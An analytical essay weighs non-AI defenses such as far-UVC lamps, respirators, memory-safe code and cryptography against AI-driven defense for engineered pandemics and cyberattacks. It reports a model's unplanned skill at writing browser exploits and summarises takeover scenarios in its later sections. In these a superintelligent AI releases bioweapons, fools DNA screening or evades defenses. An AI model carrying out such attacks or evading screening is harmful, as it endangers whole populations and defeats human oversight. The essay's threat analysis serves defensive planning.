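# Defenses Against AI-Enabled Threats That Do Not Depend on AI

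## What it means for a defense not to depend on AI

Some protections against engineered pandemics and automated cyberattacks contain no artificial intelligence (AI). Ultraviolet lamps inactivate airborne viruses, respirators filter them out of the air a person breathes, and sound encryption keeps a stolen file unreadable. All of these would work even if nobody had built a capable AI system. Many people who worry about AI-assisted attacks want to fund such protections because improving AI for defenders tends to improve it for attackers too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, work on AI for defense may also speed up offensive capabilities, and may shift the advantage between the two sides in ways that are hard to predict.

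A test at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives some support to this worry. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had two models write exploits (programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack) for flaws in the Firefox browser. The older model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's outer protections, so these counts measure skill at one stage of an attack, not break-ins to real browsers. Anthropic had not trained the new model for this skill. Carlini and colleagues attribute it to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they report also made the model much better at repairing flaws. A funder who wanted only better repairs would therefore also have funded the improvement in writing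 exploits.

In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that Anthropic has a commercial interest in how powerful its models appear. He still accepts that current systems from several developers, including open-source ones, have become very good at finding and exploiting flaws.

### Two meanings of dual use

A tool or piece of knowledge is dual use when it serves both protection and harm. In the debate over defensive AI, people use the term for two different cases without distinguishing them.

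Through capability spillover, spending on a defense makes AI systems more capable, which helps attackers even if they never use the defensive product. The Mythos result shows how this can happen, because the skill came from general improvement, which is useful to everyone.

In ordinary dual use, the defensive tool itself can do harm in the wrong hands. A program that scans software for weak points helps attackers as well as defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives the example of AI that analyzes large streams of data to help a government understand its society, which the same government could use for surveillance. Ordinary dual use does not always end badly for defenders. Carlini and colleagues recall the arrival of fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input until something crashes. Critics feared that fuzzers would help attackers find flaws. Fuzzers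 did help attackers, but they are now also a standard tool for securing widely used code.

Misuse and spillover need different remedies. A developer can limit the misuse of a tool by choosing who gets it, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source maintainers. Limits on access do much less about spillover, because other developers can still release similar models. By May 2026, as Schneier notes, the UK's AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, was comparable in capability to Mythos Preview. A defense can also avoid one problem but not the other. Funding encryption need not improve any AI system, but encryption can still be misused because it hides criminals' messages as well as hospitals'.

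### The load-bearing test

A defense depends on AI if its protection fails when the AI is removed or outmatched. One way to test this is to ask whether the protection would still work without the AI, and then whether it would still work with the AI in place if the attacker's AI were much better than it is today.

An AI intrusion detector monitors a computer network and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Typically, its model has a statistical picture of normal activity and scores new activity by how far it departs from that picture. The detector depends on AI in two ways. Without the model, traffic still flows, but the only alarms come from whatever hand-written rules the organization has kept. Even with the model, an attacker who has much better AI can make an intrusion look enough like normal activity to keep its score below the alarm threshold, and the defender's only reply within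 this scheme is a better model. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) notes that the pattern recognition used to detect anomalies can also help someone build attacks that evade detection.

A physical login key does not depend on AI. It is a small device that stores a secret number, the private key, and never releases it. When the user registers the device, the website receives a matching public key. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, the user touches the device, and the device signs the challenge together with the web address that requested it. The site then checks the signature against the public key. None of this uses AI, and it still protects the account when the attacker does. The attacker's AI may write a flawless imitation of a bank's email and build a perfect copy of its login page, and the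 customer may believe both. But the copy has a different web address, so the real bank will reject any signature it collects.

An attacker can still get around the key. A help-desk worker may reset the account for a persuasive caller, or the software that checks the signatures may contain a mistake. Better AI helps attackers with both. Carlini and colleagues found weaknesses in the most popular cryptography libraries, including one that let an attacker bypass checks on certificates, the digital documents used to verify a website's identity. These errors were in the code that implements the mathematics. The mathematics itself held up better, and SHA-2, a function widely used to check data, remained unbroken when they wrote. So the test has to cover the whole path from attacker to target, and a particular product can fail it even if the protection passes in principle.

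Carlini and colleagues draw a related distinction between protections that work by friction, making an attack tedious, and protections that impose a hard barrier. They expect friction to weaken considerably, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly and at scale. Their results on Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, show that the distinction is not sharp. After several thousand scans, Mythos Preview had found many flaws that an outsider could trigger remotely, but Linux's layered protections stopped it from turning any of them into a successful remote attack. Starting from an ordinary user account, it did gain full control in nearly a dozen cases by chaining two, three or four flaws. Carlini and colleagues list placing the core of the system at a random location in memory among the hard barriers. Some of these chains defeated that measure by using one flaw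 to learn the location and another to exploit it, so a barrier of this kind holds only until an attacker finds one more flaw.

The second step of the test also rules out defenses that contain no AI but still fail against it. For example, a bank clerk who identifies customers by voice uses no AI, but a good voice clone can fool him. The defenses of interest rely on something that attackers cannot easily overcome with better AI, such as the physics of a filter or the difficulty of a mathematical problem.

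### Three places where AI can enter

AI can be used to research a defense, to build and install it, or to operate it day to day. Only the last use makes the defense depend on AI in the plain sense. Suppose a model suggests a better filter material for a respirator. Once a factory has made the filter and a laboratory has measured it, the filter stops particles whether or not the model still exists. The US defense research agency DARPA funds a program called TRACTOR, in which AI agents rewrite old software in a safer programming language. The rewritten software also runs without the agents.

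AI that helps build a defense can introduce a mistake that remains after the AI is no longer in use. Defenders can protect themselves with a check that does not rely on trusting the AI, such as an instrument that measures a lamp's output or a compiler that rejects unsafe code. Without such a check, the defense inherits the weaknesses of the model that helped build it.

The other qualification concerns continuous repair. Software may stay safe only because AI finds and patches its flaws before an attacker's AI finds them. Even though the running program contains no AI model, this defense depends on AI because the protection lapses as soon as the patching stops or falls behind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), AI identified 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a competition in automated repair, and patched 61% of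 them. Well over a third of the planted flaws were therefore left open to an attacker with a better model.

Using AI in research or construction may also cause a little spillover into AI progress, since the customer pays an AI developer. Buying some hours of an existing model contributes much less than paying to train a stronger one, though both can contribute.

### Five defenses

There are five main candidates for defenses that do not depend on AI. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light of about 200 to 235 nanometers, usually 222, which inactivates microbes and hardly penetrates living skin. Stockpiled respirators, including reusable rubber-like masks with replaceable filters, would let people keep working through an outbreak even if no one had identified the pathogen. Memory-safe programming languages, such as Rust, prevent a large class of flaws in which a program reads or writes memory it should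 not touch. Cryptography protects data and proves identity using problems believed to be infeasible to solve without a secret key. Hardware security modules (HSMs) are tamper-resistant devices that store such keys and use them without revealing them.

AI might help design the lamps or rewrite the code, but none of the five defenses needs an AI model for day-to-day operation. Each has a history outside the debate over AI, which also limits what anyone can claim for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists similar measures, including medical stockpiles, multi-factor authentication and offline backups, as examples of how a society can build resilience. It draws these examples from earlier threats that did not involve AI, and finds little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against AI-enabled threats.

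### Differential technological development

The policy of pushing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones is called differential technological development. Nick Bostrom introduced the term, though not the concept (Nielsen, 2024). In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, somebody will probably develop it even if it is banned, and that for the most dangerous technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But governments and funders can influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He concluded that they should try to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. His examples for biology were vaccines, drugs, sensors, diagnostics and protective gear.

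Two of Bostrom's remarks apply to AI. He considered developments that advance offense and defense equally to be neutral for security, unless responsible countries make them first and so gain a lead. He also thought superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was worth having early because it would help against other dangers, although he acknowledged that it has dangers of its own. One can accept his principle that some technologies should come before others and still reject his application of it to superintelligence, and much of the disagreement about AI-driven defense is over that application.

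*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a tool for research funders and regulators. It draws on climate policy, in which governments speed up low-emission energy to displace fossil fuels. The paper sorts risk-reducing technologies into defensive technologies, safety technologies, and substitutes, which do the same job with less hazard. Under this scheme, a respirator is defensive, while a memory-safe language is closer to a substitute for the older languages that permit memory errors. The approach requires someone to foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and the paper claims only that both are sometimes possible. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renamed the approach but kept the argument. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, took up the same idea in d/acc, his programme of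 defensive acceleration, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27* describes.

### The offense-defense balance

To decide which technologies count as protective, one needs a way to compare their effects on the two sides. Scholars of war call this the offense-defense balance, a concept that Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, traces to the political scientist Robert Jervis in 1978. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as a ratio between the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory and the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Applied more widely, it can be written

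$$B = \frac{C_A}{C_D},$$

where $C_A$ is what a successful attack costs and $C_D$ is what it costs to prevent one. A higher $B$ favors the defender. The old rule of thumb that an invading army needs three times the defender's numbers corresponds to a $B$ of about 3.

If AI is neutral and makes attack and defense each $k$ times cheaper, $k$ cancels and the ratio $B$ does not change. But if a small hospital never adopts the defensive tools, its costs do not fall, and the ratio it faces drops to $B/k$. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) likewise stresses that results favorable to defense assume companies will invest in it. A barrier that raises $C_A$ without AI improves the ratio without changing $k$.

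*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered flaws, and finds that growing investment on both sides favors offense at low levels and defense at high ones. In software, this happens because a program has a limited stock of flaws, and once defenders have searched thoroughly, they have already fixed most of what an attacker finds. If AI in effect multiplies everyone's effort, which side it favors depends on how much effort both sides have already put into a given piece of software.

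Researchers disagree about whether AI is neutral between offense and defense. Corsi and colleagues call advanced AI systems "generally agnostic" between the two, with notable exceptions, but they argue that offensive uses are often easier to develop and deploy. The best support for parity comes from matches, reported in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), in which AI agents attacked each other's machines while keeping their own running. When a defense counted only if the machine's services stayed available, the difference between attackers' and defenders' success was not statistically significant. That is modest evidence, since a non-significant difference can mean there were too few matches, and real hospitals install updates more slowly than any contestant did. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that AI has so far mostly helped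 defenders and that the newest systems may reverse this. Lohn examines nine standard arguments for each side and concludes that cyber conflict has too many parts for a single answer.

Biology may be the clearest exception to neutrality. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-prediction model, which might still fail to find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. If that is right, keeping a lead in AI does not guarantee protection. A respirator that can filter out an airborne agent protects its wearer whether or not anyone has found a cure.

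## The case for funding defenses that do not need AI

People who want to fund lamps, respirators and sound cryptography ahead of AI-driven defense make five claims about these defenses. They rely on physics or mathematics, so they do not weaken as attackers get smarter. Funding them does not train any AI model. They work no matter who controls the strongest AI. They are useful even if nobody attacks. They can spread widely without giving a few people power over everyone else. Evidence could overturn any of these claims, though the last also includes a value judgment that power is safer when many people hold it.

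Vitalik Buterin and Andrew Snyder-Beattie have done much to develop the case. Buterin made it part of a general philosophy of technology. Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, turned it into a plan for surviving an engineered pandemic.

### Buterin's four domains

Buterin set out d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay responding to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Andreessen had argued that markets and capitalism were the way to build a better future through technology. Buterin agrees that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it is harmful, but he doubts that the profit motive alone will produce the right technologies. He argues that the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and that solar panels improved so much because decades of concern about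 the climate led governments and companies to fund research. He wants the same deliberate effort for technologies that make defense easier. The "d" in d/acc can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential.

Buterin sorts defensive technology into four domains, two concerning the physical world and two concerning information. Large-scale physical defense includes missile interceptors, but he thinks resilient infrastructure is more underrated, because he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains. Biological defense includes far-UVC lamps, air filters, masks, vaccines, cheap tests and early detection of outbreaks. He separates the two information domains by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense covers clear cases, such as someone breaking into a cryptocurrency wallet, while info defense covers cases that are harder to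 settle, such as whether a political post is misleading. One of his examples of info defense is Community Notes, a Twitter feature that displays a correction when users from across the political spectrum approve it.

Lamps and respirators belong to d/acc's biological domain, while memory-safe code, cryptography and hardware that protects keys belong to its cyber domain. But d/acc as a whole does not avoid AI. Buterin's review of the idea a year later, *d/acc* (2025), recommends using AI to build other technologies faster. It also proposes a way of funding public goods in which competing AI models extend the judgments of a human jury. Someone could accept all of d/acc and still spend the money on AI-driven defense, so the narrower case for defenses without AI needs its own support.

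### The pandemic of 2042

The 2025 review opens with a story that shows what Buterin has in mind. In 2042 a new virus appears that simulations rate as perhaps five times worse than Covid. Laboratories have just sequenced it, and the makers of pocket air testers have already sent out a software update to detect it. A vaccine recipe should follow within weeks. Most people rely on the filters and ventilation that already clean the air in the buildings they use, and about 60% also put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. Together, these measures mean that each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, and the outbreak is over two months later.

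A simple model shows how the two parts combine:

$$R = R_0\,\frac{1 - ce}{f}$$

Here $R_0$ is the number of people each patient would infect if nobody had any protection, and $R$ is the number with the measures in place. Clean air cuts transmission by a factor $f$, a share $c$ of people follow the protocol, and following it prevents a share $e$ of the infections they would otherwise cause. The story gives only $c = 0.6$. Elsewhere, Buterin guesses that better air could cut transmission fourfold. With $f = 4$ and a protocol that worked perfectly, $R$ would be a tenth of $R_0$, so the outbreak would shrink for any disease with an $R_0$ below 10. If the protocol prevented only half of those infections, the limit on $R_0$ would be about 5.7.

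Clean air alone would stop a disease with an $R_0$ below 4, while the perfect protocol without clean air would stop one only if its $R_0$ were below 2.5. The first strain of Covid had an $R_0$ of roughly 3. On these numbers, clean air is the most effective part of the system, and it doesn't require people to change their behavior. It is uncertain whether filters and lamps can cut transmission fourfold across a whole society, but trials in real buildings can address this.

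AI appears in the story twice. The narrator, who has an immune condition, has a personal AI assistant that recommends only the restaurants and events with the safest air. Other people's assistants check the mathematical proofs that the system for sharing air data protects privacy. Neither is essential by the load-bearing test, because the filters, masks and home isolation would still hold $R$ below 1 without them, although the narrator would have to choose restaurants without help. The protocol does depend on someone having already found and sequenced the virus, because the tester can't recognize it otherwise, whereas a filter needs no such information.

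### Barriers first, medicines later

Snyder-Beattie's plan, which he described in a 2025 interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, starts from this advantage. Most of his budget went to prevention, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and the plan is for the case where prevention fails. It has four parts: respirators and other protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, detection systems, and medicines or vaccines. The equipment and buildings are meant to keep power plants, water systems and hospitals running until the medicines or vaccines arrive. He prefers simple technology for this protection because nearly everyone would need it within weeks, and only things that people already own or that factories can make in bulk would be ready in time.

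Snyder-Beattie's case for barriers over medicines begins with cost. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the United States bought well over 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine for more than $1 billion. A researcher synthesized horsepox, a similar virus, for about $100,000. In terms of the offense-defense balance, that puts $B$ near 1/10,000. It would still be near 1/1,000 if the attacker had to spend ten times as much, and Snyder-Beattie struggles to think of another field of national security with such a lopsided ratio.

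On this measure alone, respirators look no better than vaccines. At the $10 apiece he hopes to reach, one for every American would cost about $3.4 billion. But if an attacker switches from smallpox to another airborne pathogen, the vaccine can become worthless, while the respirator remains as useful as before. Attackers can also engineer pathogens to resist medicines. He notes that Soviet weapons scientists created strains of plague that resisted 16 antibiotics.

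Snyder-Beattie uses a thought experiment to explain the defender's advantage. If one person is in a box, and an attacker and a defender can each release any agent they like into it, the attacker probably wins. If instead ten people are in ten connected boxes and the attacker can infect only the first, the defender can build a wall, and perhaps nine people live. Real populations are spread out like the ten boxes, and a pathogen cannot get through a wall. He doubts that even microscopic robots could burrow through filters, because they could not easily carry enough energy.

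This is the strongest version of the claim that such a defense does not weaken as attackers get smarter. An attacker might still design a pathogen that infects people at a lower dose, which would make more filtration necessary. Snyder-Beattie proposes building in a large margin to allow for this. A good reusable respirator removes about 99% of particles, a protection factor of 100. If it also filters exhaled air, two people who both wear one have a combined factor of 10,000. He believes this would stop even measles, because the human body can produce only a limited amount of aerosol. Researchers can measure both that limit and how well respirators fit in practice.

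An obvious objection is that Covid spread even though high-quality masks existed. Snyder-Beattie replies that the United States had stockpiled far too few of them, and that Covid was deadly enough to kill many people but not to make everyone take strict precautions. He points to South Korea, which contained SARS, a related disease roughly ten times deadlier. But SARS was also easier to contain because patients mostly spread it after becoming visibly ill, so its containment is weak evidence that a deadlier disease makes people more careful. It remains uncertain how many people would wear a respirator properly for months, even if their lives depended on it.

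The evidence for the other pillars varies more. For buildings, he suggests vapors of propylene glycol, a chemical used in fog machines, or its relative triethylene glycol. In studies from the 1940s, some of them in military barracks, these vapors cut airborne pathogens by a factor of about 10,000, which he now calls close to a best case. With air moving in and out, he expects a factor of about 30. He also wants to know whether households could make filters from the fiberglass in their insulation and use furnace fans to blow clean air indoors. When asked whether this would work, he said, "Someone needs to test it." The plan includes far-UVC as a longer-term measure because he doubts manufacturers could get the lamps everywhere within two years.

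Detection fits the case for AI-free defense least well. One of Snyder-Beattie's grantees, the Nucleic Acid Observatory, sequences genetic material in sewage from more than 20 sites in the United States to look for unfamiliar, dangerous pathogens. At the time of the interview, he expected that by the end of the year it could detect a new pathogen before 1% of a population was infected, which he considered too late. Better AI for designing proteins could also help an attacker write a virus whose sequence resembles nothing known. Snyder-Beattie argues that checking a sequence should be easier than inventing one, so defenders with the same tools should win. That is a conjecture, and it makes detection depend on defenders' AI keeping up with attackers' AI. If it doesn't, respirators will still work, but people may not know they need to wear them.

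The comparable evidence for cyber defense is in Buterin's *My techno-optimism*, which observes that anyone who can break into the right wallets can anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, yet most of it has not been stolen in more than a decade. A reward that large and long-standing tests defenses better than a laboratory exercise does. However, the record dates from before attackers had models as capable as today's, and Buterin concedes that thieves have taken far more than he would like. Confidence in common encryption is also empirical, since no one has proved that the mathematical problems behind it are hard, and it rests on decades of failed attempts to solve them.

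### What the money buys

A grant for respirators pays for silicone, molds and warehouses. None of the money trains a model, so this kind of spending almost by definition avoids advancing AI capabilities as a side effect. Buterin comes closest to saying this when he says that tools for living independently of long supply chains have a low risk of turning out to be useful for offense, but his remark is about misuse, and the point about model training goes beyond it.

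Whether other defenses would send money to AI developers needs checking case by case. Snyder-Beattie would like a tested guidebook on sealing and filtering homes, but he also imagines a language model that gives advice based on photographs of a house. Only the model would involve paying an AI developer, and a funder can see how much from the budget.

Some spending on these defenses may also help people who want to slow AI down. In his 2025 reply to a well-known AI scenario, Buterin notes that secure hardware would help inspectors verify a treaty limiting the most advanced AI chips.

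Funding these defenses can also bring benefits before any attack. Buterin calls this "survive and thrive" and thinks the tools that protect people from disaster are closely related to those that improve ordinary life. Clean indoor air reduces everyday infections as well as engineered ones. Batteries and solar panels supply cheap power in normal times and keep a town running when the grid fails. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the information behind it, protect privacy and let scientists use data that people would otherwise refuse to share. The sewage monitoring that Snyder-Beattie funds has already detected influenza C, a type doctors rarely test for, at levels that suggest it was about as common as influenza A in one Missouri city.

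A defense that pays for itself can keep its funding after people stop being frightened. Lamps and filters installed for their everyday benefit would also already be running when an unnoticed pathogen arrived. Researchers can measure the everyday benefit of clean air by counting infections and sick days. Stockpiled respirators are an exception because they protect nobody while they sit in a warehouse, and Snyder-Beattie admits that health workers dislike the reusable kind, which look frightening and make speech harder to understand. Supporters therefore have to defend a respirator stockpile as insurance.

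### Who has to be trusted

Buterin wants to build technology that keeps people safe "without assuming that 'the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge'". He thinks people can live more freely in places that are easy to defend. Switzerland leaves much of its power to its cantons, which he credits to its mountains as well as its politics. He also cites Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia where, according to the anthropologist James C. Scott, people long lived outside the control of states. Where attack is easy, he expects people to end up ruled by the strongest or by whoever offers them protection. The two examples are only suggestive, because other mountainous countries have had brutal governments.

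Buterin prefers defenses that ordinary people can own and inspect. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a large cryptocurrency windfall in 2021 and supports work on airborne disease, requires its projects to be open source. He hopes that clean air and quick, locally made vaccines would let governments manage a pandemic without lockdowns or mandates, which he thinks caused a lasting backlash after Covid. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses a similar idea called "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that offer safety without taking away individual freedom.

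To show that others share his worry about concentrated power, Buterin ran nine polls asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolized by one group with a ten-year lead. A majority chose delay in every poll. The samples were small, and people who answer his polls are unlikely to be typical. The polls also didn't test whether defensive technology spreads power. In *d/acc* he acknowledges that companies own the leading projects in most of the fields he cares about, including vaccines and hardware. If only one firm can make or repair a lamp that protects people from a virus, those people depend on that firm. In case strong AI is only a few years away, he also suggests legal liability and a way to pause industrial AI hardware.

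### The reply to AI 2027

The hardest case for these claims is an attack by the strongest AI itself. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which developers build superhuman AI by 2027. In one of its two endings, the leading AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) takes no position on whether such AI will come so soon. He objects that the scenario gives the attacker enormous new powers but leaves everyone else's defenses roughly unchanged, even though medicine in the same scenario cures cancer and aging by 2029.

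Buterin estimates that stacked measures could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of perhaps 10 to 20. Better air contributes a factor of 4, immediate testing and quarantine a factor of 3, and a modest strengthening of the immune system a factor of 1.5, which multiply to 18. He concludes that even measles could no longer spread. Estimates of the $R_0$ of measles usually run from 12 to 18, so his conclusion holds near the top of his range but fails at the bottom, where each patient would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 others. Of the three measures, only better air works without testing, cooperation or new medicine. He presents the figures as rough guesses and expects future technology to improve them.

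Buterin's argument does not need the defenses to be perfect. An AI that already holds a powerful position has much to lose, so a high chance that its attack would at least partly fail might deter it. Snyder-Beattie similarly says that barriers could make biological weapons less attractive to an AI. This reasoning assumes that the AI weighs its prospects and would lose less by waiting than by attacking. Neither man can test that assumption on any existing system. Buterin also excludes mosquito-sized drones and mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognize, though he doubts that either could produce the sudden, complete victory in the scenario.

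The defense also fails if the hostile AI controls every local authority responsible for physical security, can hack everyone's defenses at once, or controls information so completely that people lose the will to protect themselves.

Buterin relies heavily on AI here. He expects software to become very hard to attack, because developers with powerful bug-finding agents could remove the flaws before release. His evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, which he got by asking an AI research tool to survey the subject. He adds that if millions of superintelligent copies cannot write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence is weaker than the scenario claims. To counter manipulation, he wants everyone to have a loyal AI on their own device that warns them of deception. He also expects the world's second-strongest AI to install the lamps and filters.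 The filters would keep working without it, but the protections against hacking and persuasion would fail the load-bearing test if the attacker's AI were far better.

The reply therefore depends on how far the strongest AI gets ahead of the rest. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that if every AI improves exponentially, their relative strength stays the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens, and in the worst case a single breakthrough puts one developer too far ahead to catch. He concedes that defense is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead, and he supports slowing down superintelligent AI. He also wants capable AI to spread widely enough to prevent such a lead, but he opposes any effort to speed up the frontier. A funder who chose respirators to avoid strengthening AI would have reason to hesitate over spreading capable AI, since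 the models that help a second country keep up would also be available to its attackers.

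## The cases for AI-driven defense and for restraint

The defenses in Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* rely on AI to find bugs and to warn people of manipulation, and by his own account they fail if one AI gets far ahead of the rest. Some critics conclude from these concessions that defenders will need AI anyway and should plan for that. Others conclude that no outside defense can contain the most advanced systems, so governments must stop companies from building them.

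### Defense at machine speed

The case for AI-driven defense starts with two delays. Suppose someone discovers a flaw in a program. Attackers need a time $t_A$ to turn it into a working attack, and a hospital needs a time $t_D$ to get the repair and install it. If the hospital is slower, attackers have a window of

$$W = t_D - t_A.$$

If the hospital takes 30 days and the attackers take 25, the window is 5 days. If a model then writes the attack in one day, the window grows to 29 days, even though the hospital is no slower. These figures are invented, but the recent jump in Claude models' success at writing exploits suggests that $t_A$ is falling. A hospital cannot rebuild all its old software in a month, so it has to shorten $t_D$, and supporters of AI-driven defense expect that only AI can search and repair code fast enough. But AI can shorten only part of that delay, because even if a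 model writes the repair in minutes, staff still have to test it on the scanners and find a time to switch them off.

Biology has a similar gap, because people must learn of an outbreak before they put on respirators. They also can't rely on filters forever, so someone has to design vaccines and treatments. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to very advanced AI, argues more generally in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that rapid AI progress would force decisions much faster than human institutions normally work, with little time for trial and error.

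OpenAI makes the case for AI-driven defense in biology in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, a plan it published in June 2026. In April it had introduced GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for biology and drug research, and in May it announced Rosalind Biodefense, which helps selected developers build tools for pandemic preparedness. Under the plan, OpenAI will give trusted institutions its advanced biological models, help them develop medical countermeasures, support early warning, improve tests and emergency planning, and measure the results. For early warning, a model might sort through genetic sequences from sewage or other samples, combine them with hospital and farm records, and pick out signals for experts to examine.

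OpenAI does not claim that models can do this alone, and acknowledges that progress depends on laboratories, factories and public-health agencies. It also suggests using AI to speed up work on respirators and clean-air technology, which overlaps with the case for AI-free defenses. Early-warning systems that need a model to interpret the signals would fail the load-bearing test. OpenAI gives no figures for how much time its models save biologists, and the fifth action is largely a promise to find out. The company also has a commercial interest in the models it recommends.

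To limit misuse, OpenAI checks that institutions have a public-interest mission, relevant expertise and internal rules for using the models before it grants them access. It monitors use, can narrow or revoke access, and does not approve dangerous research that makes pathogens more harmful. Anthropic applied the same logic to software when it restricted the release of Mythos Preview, which let maintainers repair flaws before attackers had an equally strong model. Even a short head start like this one can have a lasting effect, because the repaired flaws stay repaired.

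Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, propose pursuing this kind of head start as a general strategy. They expect markets to produce most valuable AI applications eventually, but a deliberate push might bring a fashionable application forward by only weeks or months, and a neglected one by perhaps years. When AI is improving quickly, they argue, even a small gain could mean that a protective capability arrives before the dangerous one it is meant to counter. Their examples include systems that detect a threatening virus early enough to contain it, better information security, which would make powerful models harder to steal, and forecasting and negotiation tools, which could help governments see dangers coming and agree on what to do.

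Their methods are collecting specialized data, building benchmarks, writing software around existing models, and persuading companies to assign computing power to the task. They leave out basic learning algorithms, which they consider too general to speed up for one application alone.

### Two answers to the charge of spillover

OpenAI answers that the capabilities are spreading anyway, and it wants trusted partners to build the strongest defensive uses before "less responsible actors" can use similar capabilities for harm. This is a better answer to misuse than to spillover, because OpenAI is a leading developer whose own research and products contribute to the spread of AI. The plan contains no estimate of how much later others would reach the same capabilities without that contribution.

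Forethought addresses the charge more directly in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). An automated negotiation tool, for example, is peripheral to AI research. It might hasten powerful AI by adding to the hype and attracting investment, or delay it by drawing talented people away from core work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small. A tool that automates research in one field is different, because it may help to automate research in others. For a tool like that, Forethought compares the benefit of having it early with the value of the preparation time that would be lost. In symbols, the tool is worth building if

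$$b > \delta v,$$

where $b$ is the benefit of having the tool sooner, $\delta$ is how much sooner powerful AI arrives because of it, and $v$ is the value of each extra month of preparation.

Nobody can measure $\delta$ or $v$ well, and someone who thinks society is badly unprepared will set $v$ high. Forethought accepts that no single answer may satisfy everyone. Its rule also favors AI-free defenses where the protection is similar, since $\delta$ for a warehouse of respirators is practically zero. Some of its advice on which investments last favors them too, because it recommends work that markets neglect and work that will be slow to automate, such as experiments that depend on slow biological processes. A trial that counts infections under germicidal lamps over several winters fits that description better than most software does.

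Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer benchmarks that improve a model at one task without improving it much at others, but they think a benchmark can still be worth building if it improves the model more at the target task than elsewhere. This standard is reasonable, but it requires funders to judge how far a skill will transfer. That is hard to do, as Mythos Preview's unplanned skill at writing exploits shows.

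Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, had other reservations about *AI Tools for Existential Security*. One warned against making so much of the world's security depend on unreliable or untrustworthy AI systems. Another thought about 5% of people working on existential risk should focus on such tools, rather than the 30% that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest, partly because politicians and businesses already want better forecasting and negotiation tools.

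### The case for restraint

If the attacker is the most advanced AI in the world, defenders may have no AI that is both strong enough to help and safe enough to trust. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it. Training adjusts billions of numbers in such a system until it performs well, but nobody can reliably interpret those numbers or edit them to give the system a chosen goal.

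In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, on the book's companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to people who hope that more time would leave the world better defended. They discuss laws to stop laboratories from making dangerous DNA. If only American laboratories had to comply, a laboratory elsewhere might accept an order for such DNA at a high enough price. A simple list of banned viruses would miss new ones, and a sufficiently smart AI might fool a more intelligent screening system.

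They also argue that AI-driven cyber defense faces a dilemma, because weak AI can find only superficial flaws, while an AI capable of securing the whole internet against a superintelligence would almost certainly be dangerous itself. Mythos Preview has since found flaws in cryptography libraries that were not superficial, but Anthropic restricted access to it because of the same skills.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find another route even if governments secured both DNA synthesis and the internet. It might found a religion, buy robots and build its own secret laboratory, or do something that nobody can foresee. Nobody can test the claim about unforeseeable routes, which counts equally against every defense, good or bad. A filter stops infectious particles even if they come from a secret laboratory. Their argument is more convincing when it rests on the number of possible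 routes, because a filter blocks only one of them.

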